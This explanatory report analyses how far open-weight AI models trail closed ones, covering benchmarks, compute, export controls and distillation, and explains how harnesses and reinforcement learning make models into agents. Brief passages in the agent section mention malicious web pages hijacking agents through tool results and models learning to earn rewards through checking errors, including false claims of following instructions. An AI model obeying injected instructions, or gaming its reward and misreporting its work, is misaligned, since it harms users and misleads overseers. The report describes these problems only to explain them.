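Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up, which affects the lag in months but not the gap in points. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every score. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, even if it is probably worse. Four months of progress at the long-run rate is about 4.7 points, so the rule in effect leaves out about three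 points of the eight-point gap.

When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The remaining one-month difference is within the margin of error, because Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at 14 points a year.

Four months is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of the gap. Leading closed models less than four months old were significantly better than the best open model. Those about four to six months old also scored higher, but the data could not rule out a tie. A better estimate is that closed models first had the abilities of spring 2026's open models six or seven months earlier.

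### Public and private tests

Developers can raise scores on a public benchmark without making a model much more useful. They may fail to remove the questions from the training data, or train on large numbers of similar tasks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-model developers do this more than their closed rivals, which would make the lag look shorter on public benchmarks than it is.

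The spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, supports this. It divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open model doing so. About 110 of these intervals were usable. By that spring, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

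CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a similar pattern and are better controlled, because CAISI ran all the tests itself and chose them before it saw any results. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as about equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 91%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 92%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 63%.

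Training towards the tests explains at most part of this difference. On the public tests where V4 Pro did well, scores are already close to the maximum. GPT-5.4 mini scored 93% on one of the mathematics sets and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, although CAISI puts the two about 500 points apart overall. Such a test would show a small gap even if nobody had trained for it. V4 Pro also did badly on a public test of hard hacking puzzles, scoring 32% against 46% for Opus.

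An earlier CAISI evaluation supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks, none of them new or secret. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, which tests multi-step hacking problems, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Open models apparently fall behind on long, difficult tasks even when the questions are public, and private benchmarks contain many such tasks.

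The private tests also have faults, several of which make the lag look too long. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Testers also have to send their questions to a closed developer's servers to test its model, so the questions are not entirely secret from that developer. To keep the questions from Chinese developers, testers often run open models through other hosting companies, whose software sometimes has bugs that lower the scores. The true lag on unfamiliar work in spring 2026 was therefore probably longer than public benchmarks suggest but somewhat shorter than eight to ten months.

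### Elicitation and unreleased models

A score also depends on elicitation, or how well testers get a model to perform. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. A tester who skipped these steps would have underrated GLM-5.2. This is less of a risk with closed models because their developers run them.

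Test settings sometimes favour the open model. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot reported all of K3's results at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than comparable tests of its closed rivals. A customer who pays by the token and runs K3 at lower effort to save money might get weaker results.

Closed developers can also have better models than they sell. The formula counts from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and estimates that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing its Mythos model and releasing Fable 5. Open developers also wait between training and release, so the technical lead is the public lag plus the difference between the two delays.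 If a closed developer waits three months longer than an open one, a public lag of three months means a technical lead of six. The public lag is the right figure for a customer choosing a model, but it understates how far ahead the closed laboratories are.

No benchmark fully captures what it is like to work with a model. Cloutier and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on software engineering, web research and customer service tasks, and it scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which is a lag of zero by the formula. But they prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because they don't trust public benchmarks to predict real work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cites a website design test by the evaluator Arena in which K3 also beat Fable 5. Narrow tests like this one can support very different conclusions about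 the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

### The trend since 2024

The table below gives $D - T$, calculated from the scores in the September 2026 edition of ECI. Each open model listed had the highest score of any open model when its weights were released, and it counts as matching a closed model only if its score is at least as high.

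| Open model | Weights published | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 days |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 100 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
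| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 144 days |

On these figures, the lag was about a month in mid-2024 and again when R1 came out. It widened to five to seven months during 2025, then shortened a little with Kimi K3. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was also shortest around the release of R1 and then grew until spring 2026, on both public and private tests. According to Raschka, the lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro.

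Individual entries are uncertain because most scores have a margin of error of one to three points, and they also depend on the index used. On the Progress Index, R1 was 130 days behind at release rather than 34, because there it only matched o1-preview, an earlier version of OpenAI's o1. On the same index, K3 is 95 days behind rather than 144.

Two other series show open models steadily catching up. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag falls from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The series starts with DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, which was 9.8 months behind on the Intelligence Index but only about three and a half months behind on ECI. yaroslavvb used a version of the Intelligence Index made up of tests chosen to challenge the models of 2026. Older models score low on it and their order is less reliable, so the choice of index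 may explain much of the steep fall.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They report that this time has halved with every era. Open models took eight and a half months to catch up in reasoning and between 4.8 and six months in agents. But the trend rests on only three eras, whose boundaries the analysts drew themselves, so it is a weak basis for extrapolation. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the latest one. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

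CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro described a fairly steady lead of about eight months, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* concluded from it that Chinese models were losing ground. Two months later, CAISI estimated a shorter lead over GLM-5.2. The rise in Epoch's averages from three months to four is also weak evidence of a widening gap. The earlier average covered almost three years, its interval included four months, and Epoch changed how it calculated the average between the two.

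The leading open models came close to the leading closed ones in July 2024 and January 2025, fell further behind later in 2025, and regained some ground in the second half of 2026. The evidence doesn't support a steady trend in either direction since 2024.

Even so, the same lag now means a larger difference in ability. Before reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of 3 points. The score now rises by 14 points a year, so the same lag means a gap of 7. thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now" and estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six, which was fewer months than before.

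### Chinese and American open models

In mid-2024 the leading open model was American, Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek V3 overtook it that December, and every later model in the ECI table is Chinese. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, beat OpenAI's three-month-old gpt-oss on every benchmark except Cybench, or seven of eight. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143.1 on ECI in June 2026, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 followed within two weeks with 152.0. That 8.9-point gap equals more than seven months of progress at the closed frontier.

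American developers then partly caught up. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small scored 150.2 in July, though Kimi K3 scored 157.3 the same month. In December, Raschka estimated that the leading American model was about three months behind the leading Chinese one, because Ergo matched a closed model from June and K3.1 Pro matched one from September.

Amazon published Ergo's weights somewhere between four weeks and a little over four months after a Chinese developer first released those of an equally good model, so the American lag was not necessarily three months. K3, whose weights appeared on 27 July, only matched a closed model from April, so Ergo must have scored higher than K3. The first Chinese open model at Ergo's level therefore came out after 27 July and no later than K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

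## What sets the size of the gap

The size of the gap depends heavily on computing power, how quickly methods spread, what developers can learn from their rivals' models, and how much a company will spend on a model it gives away. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models at release, even though no export rule limits how many Nvidia chips Amazon can buy. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, even though US rules restrict Moonshot from importing the best chips.

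### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. A common rule of thumb is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

For the K2-Horizon flagship, with 23 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, this gives about $2.1\times10^{24}$. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers, but closed developers rarely do, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence, such as how many chips a company has. Epoch AI therefore attaches a confidence label to each of its estimates. The table lists some of these estimates with ECI scores from the May 2026 edition.

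| Model | Weights | Released | Operations ($10^{24}$) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (update) | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
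| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |

On these figures, GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and 13 times as much as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released two days before GPT-5. OpenAI had the chips to make a stronger open model and chose not to. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 86 times the one for K2.5, which scored slightly higher six months later. Unless xAI used its chips very inefficiently, the Grok estimate is probably too high.

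Anthropic cautioned in December 2026 that public estimates for its own models are also too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of that year's Claude models below $10^{26}$ operations, and many considerably lower. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, added that the figure includes post-training. In reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

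That ceiling is still 17 times the estimate for K2.5. But Moonshot released K2.5 in January, and its much larger Kimi K3, released in July, is a fairer match for the Claude models that came out later in the year. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2.5. If Moonshot trained both on the same number of tokens, K3 took about $1.9\times10^{25}$ operations, and most Claude models of 2026 took at most about five times that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model in Our World in Data's chart of Epoch's figures, about $9.4\times10^{26}$, or some 50 times the rough figure for K3. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate. Nobody outside these companies can say with much confidence how large the difference in compute is.

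The final training run is also only one use of a company's chips. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms but still considers compute an important foundation for research. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once. Two companies that use similar amounts of compute for their final training runs could therefore differ much more in how much they use for experiments.

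### Chip controls and remote access

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a long-term tightening "in fits and starts". Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions one reported case, in which Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

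A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers of advanced US chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. According to KIberblick, this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

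That is very little for a flagship model. An H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second. If 750 of them sustained 40% of that speed, they would need more than seven months to perform the estimated $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations for K2.5, and about two years for the rough K3 figure. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten both times, but a developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers.

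Morrison Foerster explains that spreading the work over several sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance workloads over a network. The rule also applies when a data centre's owner switches existing chips to Chinese customers. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. To reduce smuggling, the rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the US.

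Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. Because the lag grows by a day every day between releases, doubling the interval would add about three months to the average lag, even if each new flagship were as close to the frontier on its release day as the last. However, other developers could release models in between, and so could Moonshot, which made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training.

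The controls still leave Chinese developers some compute. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and the US government may grant some licences. But the controls make each experiment more expensive, which hurts most when a developer needs many of them to find out what works.

### Methods that followers can copy

Better methods let a developer reach an old score with less compute. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, K2.5's estimated compute is about a quarter of GPT-4's, though K2.5 scored 22 points higher and came out almost three years later. Chinese open models also improved by about six points between May 2025 and January 2026, while their estimated compute rose by less than half.

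Epoch AI has tried to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute, by comparing frontier models' capabilities with the compute that went into them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the gain at about sixfold a year, so a score that takes $6\times10^{25}$ operations this year should take $10^{25}$ next year. If the leader has $R$ times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the follower catches up after

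$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

With $R=11$, as for GPT-5 and K2.5, and $g=6$, the lag would be about 16 months, but K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Over that time, a sixfold yearly gain accounts for a factor of only about 2.3, which leaves a factor of almost five unexplained. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and may be too high, or Moonshot may have been unusually efficient. Moonshot may also have learned from other companies' models, or K2.5 may have done better on benchmarks than in real work. We cannot tell from the compute estimates which of these matters most.

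Open developers quickly learn methods from each other's publications. Z.ai and Amazon can read Moonshot's technical reports, for example, but so can OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't have to publish their own methods in return. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its peers. If so, part of the closed companies' lead consists of knowledge. Chip controls don't protect that knowledge, and departing employees can take it with them.

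Some methods also help followers less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but help more as compute grows. In his invented example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. A developer limited to small experiments might therefore discard a method that a rival with more compute would find useful. Since the leading open developers already train at $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, this effect probably hampers their search for new methods more than their use of published ones.

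Open developers also spend compute on making their models cheap to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that recent open-weight models had about 20 times as much training data per active parameter as the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended for getting the most out of a fixed amount of training compute. Training a smaller model on more data can save users money, but it somewhat lowers the model's peak ability. Closed developers have the same incentive, so it is unclear how much this adds to the gap.

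### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model to answer questions or carry out tasks, keeps the good results and trains a "student" model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe the procedure in detail. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training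 smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several agents to train a smaller model for the same job.

Distillation can transfer particular skills, answer formats and ways of approaching a problem, but not the teacher model's weights or full abilities. The developer still needs a capable base model and plenty of compute, and the teacher's answers cover only what someone has asked and the provider has allowed. Because the developer has to wait until the teacher is available, distillation can shorten the lag but would not by itself put a follower ahead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

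Distillation is legal and common outside China too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In July, Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed.

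Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Neither side has produced a good measure of how much distillation contributes. An American company can count the suspicious queries it receives, but it can't tell from that count how much its answers improved the student model. The obvious experiment is to train two copies of the same base model, one with the teacher's answers and one without. A Chinese developer could run it, but would have little reason to publish a result that either exposed it to sanctions or looked self-serving.

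Recent attempts to block distillation provide some indirect evidence. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the project told Reuters that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reports. That suggests that training on another model's answers mattered, at least for this model. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot began distilling from other models when OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. Blocks by some companies may therefore only lead developers to distill from other companies' models.

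### Kimi K3's uneven results

American and British government testers found Kimi K3 much weaker at attacking software than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about hacking. If Moonshot relied heavily on Claude's answers, its training data would have included plenty of general knowledge and programming but few examples of difficult attacks. The testers had switched off the filters on the American models, so they measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

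The article also reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 became available on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot started selling K3 on 16 July, which left 37 days to collect the outputs, train on them and test the result. That may be enough time for a late stage of post-training, but not for pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have collected outputs from earlier Claude models over a longer period.

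K3's uneven scores are weak evidence for distillation because they have other plausible explanations. Kimi K2 Thinking was already far behind on hacking in November 2025, and open models tend to do worse on long, difficult tasks. They were about as far behind in reasoning about furniture assembly, a subject no safety filter blocks. Moonshot may also have removed hacking material from K3's training data, as it later said it did for K3.1 Pro.

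Testing K3 on many equally difficult subjects, some of which Anthropic's filters block, would be more informative. If K3 did badly only on the blocked subjects, that would be evidence of distillation, but the same pattern could appear if its developer had removed dangerous material for safety reasons.

### Forecasts

In late November 2026, most published forecasts predicted a wider gap. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, from The Information, predicts trouble for Chinese developers because they are losing access to chips and to American models' outputs at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, says the lag could reach nine months and cites immature Chinese chips as a further cause. These forecasts assume that the US government enforces the new rule and grants few licences, that Chinese chips remain poor substitutes,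 and that developers can't find other models whose outputs they can train on. Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta already casts doubt on the last assumption.

The case for a stable or narrower gap depends on better methods making up for a shortage of chips. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which is built on a 750-billion-parameter model, match models three or four times that size. Similarly, backslashN takes Anthropic's disclosure as evidence that developers with much less compute could soon build models close to today's frontier. But reaching today's frontier is easier than keeping up as it advances, so the gap will narrow only if useful methods reach followers faster than the leaders find new ones.

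McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research into algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs stop growing. This would widen the gap if the leaders kept their best research models and the resulting methods to themselves, and could narrow it if open models became good enough to do the same research. The last acceleration, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024 and connects with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, did not clearly favor either outcome. DeepSeek matched o1 on ECI within five weeks of its release, but open models then fell further behind during 2025.

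All these forecasts concern Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models. The open-weight gap would also widen if those developers sold their best models instead of publishing them, and would narrow if an American company with unrestricted access to chips published the weights of its strongest model.

The new rule's effect will take time to show. Data centres have until February to obtain licences, and much of the training for any flagship released in early 2027 will have happened before then. If the lag grows later that year, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from that of the crackdown on distillation, because the two happened at almost the same time.

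## How a downloaded model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model can only produce text, so it can't open a file or run a program. To build an agent, a developer adds a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds back the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code are harnesses for programming. If the model accepts images, a harness can also let it operate a screen.

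### The loop

The harness first adds each tool's name, purpose and arguments to the context, which is all the text the model processes at once. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report by Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, gives an example with a weather tool that requires a city and optionally takes a date. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Beijing and Shanghai, and the model writes two calls, each with the tool's name and arguments between special markers. The harness recognises the markers, looks up the weather and adds both results to the context. The model then continues from the longer text.

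This works only if the model keeps to a format that a program can read. Most developers use JSON, a standard notation for structured data, for the arguments. But JSON needs a backslash before every quotation mark inside text, so the code `print("done")` becomes `print(\"done\")`. A long file may need hundreds of extra backslashes. Z.ai put each argument between plain tags instead, so that GLM-4.5 could write most code as it would appear in a file.

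Suppose a shop's software has a function that should take a percentage off an order, and the function's test fails. The user types "fix the failing test". The harness gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for replacing text in a file.

The model's first output is a call to run the tests, such as `{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest"}}`. At this point it has only written text. The harness checks that the tool exists, perhaps asks the user for permission, runs the command and adds the output to the context. The output shows that a 10% discount on an order of 50 should give 45, but the function returned 40. The harness runs the model again, and its second output is a call to read the file, which contains the line `return total - discount`. This subtracts 10 instead of 10%. The third output calls the editing tool to change the line to `return total *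 (1 - discount / 100)`. The fourth is a call to run the tests again, and they pass. The fifth is a short explanation with no tool call, so the harness shows it to the user and stops.

The model's weights don't change while it works as an agent, so its only memory of the task is the context. The context grows with every step, and a long task can fill it. Kimi K2 could handle 128,000 tokens of context in 2025, and K3.1 Pro can handle a million. The context also holds tool results alongside the user's instructions, which is why a malicious web page can sometimes hijack an agent.

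Agents often do better when the loop runs longer. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GLM-4.5's accuracy rose steadily as Z.ai allowed it more steps. Developers can also run several loops at once. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2.5* to split a large task among parallel sub-agents, and it finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a result.

### Why the model needs special training

Any model that can follow a format can run in a harness, but it may not benefit. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests to check the fixes. In one setting, the model wrote a single fix without running anything, and in the other it worked in a loop with a command line and a file editor.

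| Model | Single fix | Agent loop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | +22.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |

Qwen3 did worse when it had tools and the chance to correct its mistakes. It was apparently bad at working in steps, rather than simply less knowledgeable about programming, because it was slightly better than DeepSeek V3 at writing a fix in one go. Moonshot ran most of these tests itself, and its setup may have favored its own model, but Claude Sonnet 4's larger gain is based on a figure from Anthropic.

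### Practice data

The internet has a lot of finished code but few records of someone trying a command, reading the error and trying something else, so developers have to create those records.

For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected from GitHub more than 3,000 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. It used language models to invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave each one tasks with a written list of what counted as success.

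Another program simulated the 20,000 invented tools, so nobody had to build them. It kept track of what each call had changed and produced occasional failures so that the agents would learn to cope with them. Language models also played the users, with different personalities and ways of writing. A further model judged every record of an agent's work against the task's list of criteria. Moonshot kept only the successful records, which gave it tens of thousands of demonstrations for fine-tuning.

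Simulated tools may behave unlike real ones, so Moonshot used real environments for programming. It ran the agent's code in sandboxes, which are isolated computers where the code can't harm anything else, and used the project's own tests to check the results.

Z.ai started earlier, before post-training, by training GLM-4.5 on large numbers of synthetic agent records and on whole code projects with their bug reports and changes. Over the same stages, it lengthened the training texts from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, because an agent trained only on short texts can't make much use of a long record.

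### Reinforcement learning over long tasks

A model that learns only from demonstrations copies what other models did. With reinforcement learning, it can find better ways of its own. Z.ai's software has GLM-4.5 attempt the same task $K$ times, gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and compares it with the average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j.$$

Training makes the tokens the model wrote more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. It ignores the tokens that came from tools, since the model didn't write those.

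If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes get $A = 0.75$ and the six failures get $-0.25$. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so training needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time. The right difficulty rises as the model improves. In Z.ai's experiments with a smaller model on mathematics, training on moderately hard problems eventually stopped helping. Switching to problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, but had solved at least once in 512 tries, produced further gains.

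Z.ai based GLM-4.5's reward on the final answer for web searches and mainly on tests for programming. If the model wrote a malformed tool call at any point, the software stopped the attempt and gave it zero. Z.ai also trained the model on single steps, rewarding a call only if the tool name and every argument matched a correct call. This teaches the format well, but it penalises a sensible alternative as heavily as a mistake. For longer tasks, Z.ai therefore rewarded the result and let the model choose its own steps.

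Rewarding only the result also has drawbacks. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including those in steps that didn't help, so it takes many attempts for the useful steps to stand out. Errors in the checking also become more serious, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. Moonshot added a separate check to Kimi K2's training to catch false claims that an instruction had been followed. Still, skills learned this way can carry over to other work. Z.ai found that training GLM-4.5 on web search and software repair also improved its general use of tools.

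Long tasks also create an engineering problem, because attempts can take anywhere from a minute to several hours, and expensive chips sit idle if training has to wait for the slowest. Z.ai used some chips to produce attempts and others to update the weights, so neither group had to wait for the other. Moonshot used the same chips for both jobs in turn, pausing unfinished attempts and resuming them in the next round.

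Moonshot's system for Kimi K2 could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes one that runs tens of thousands. codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's agent training used 51 million sandboxes.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that had only limited reinforcement learning for agents. The model still beat six leading open-weight models on a simulated telecoms helpdesk, but trailed more heavily trained models on command-line work and web research. Short conversations with a few tools seem to need much less of such training than long, open-ended tasks, although the models also differ in many other ways.

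### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2025, Z.ai trained separate specialists for reasoning, agent work and general chat, and then trained one model on their outputs. Kuaishou did the same with five specialists for KAT-Coder-V2. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI instead trained a single model on "hundreds of downstream domains" at once. Joint training avoids any loss from combining specialists, but improving the model in one field can make it worse in another. It also requires running hundreds of kinds of practice environment at the same time, and the model learns something wrong if any of them has a faulty test. Moonshot says it built a shared system for checking the environments' quality.

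K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so comparing the two gives a fair idea of what such training can add. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The testing company Surge AI found a larger gain in finance, from 5.5% to 17%. Moonshot hasn't said how much computing power the extra training took, so it is impossible to work out how much each point required.

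Moonshot also describes one long run in which K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human. At first the simulated figure collapsed within seconds, but after 167 assignments and 420 reviews it walked for 11.2 seconds. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this an illustrative anecdote rather than a measurement. That seems right, because Moonshot chose which run to publish.

### What an outside builder can do

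The simplest option is to use an open-weight model that someone else hosts. LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code* notes that Moonshot's service accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. A builder whose agent already uses one of those companies' models can often switch to Moonshot's service by changing a web address, a key and the model's name. Someone starting from nothing needs only a short program to run the loop in the discount example, though a reliable product takes much more work.

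The builder can also put an open-weight model into a ready-made harness, even one from a competitor of the model's developer. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 running in Claude Code. The full test used 8.7 billion tokens and cost about $2,700, so even measuring whether a change to the harness has helped is expensive.

Swapping an agent's model can require other changes too. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) describes an agent that looks for good solutions to design problems with many variables. The researchers replaced its usual model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Kimi K3 and then GPT-6 Astra, and ran each version ten times on three problems. K3 had the best average on one problem and GPT-6 Astra on the other two, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers declined to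 rank the models. K3 also required a different randomness setting, so the model wasn't the only difference between versions.

With the weights, the builder can fine-tune a model to use particular tools. A company could collect records of successful work in its own systems and train the model on them, as Moonshot did with records of simulated work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) offers recipes for making such data. Some details of fine-tuning depend on how the developer trained the model. For example, Moonshot recommends fine-tuning Kimi K2 with Muon, the method it used to adjust the weights in pretraining, because models pretrained with Muon respond best when they are also fine-tuned with it.

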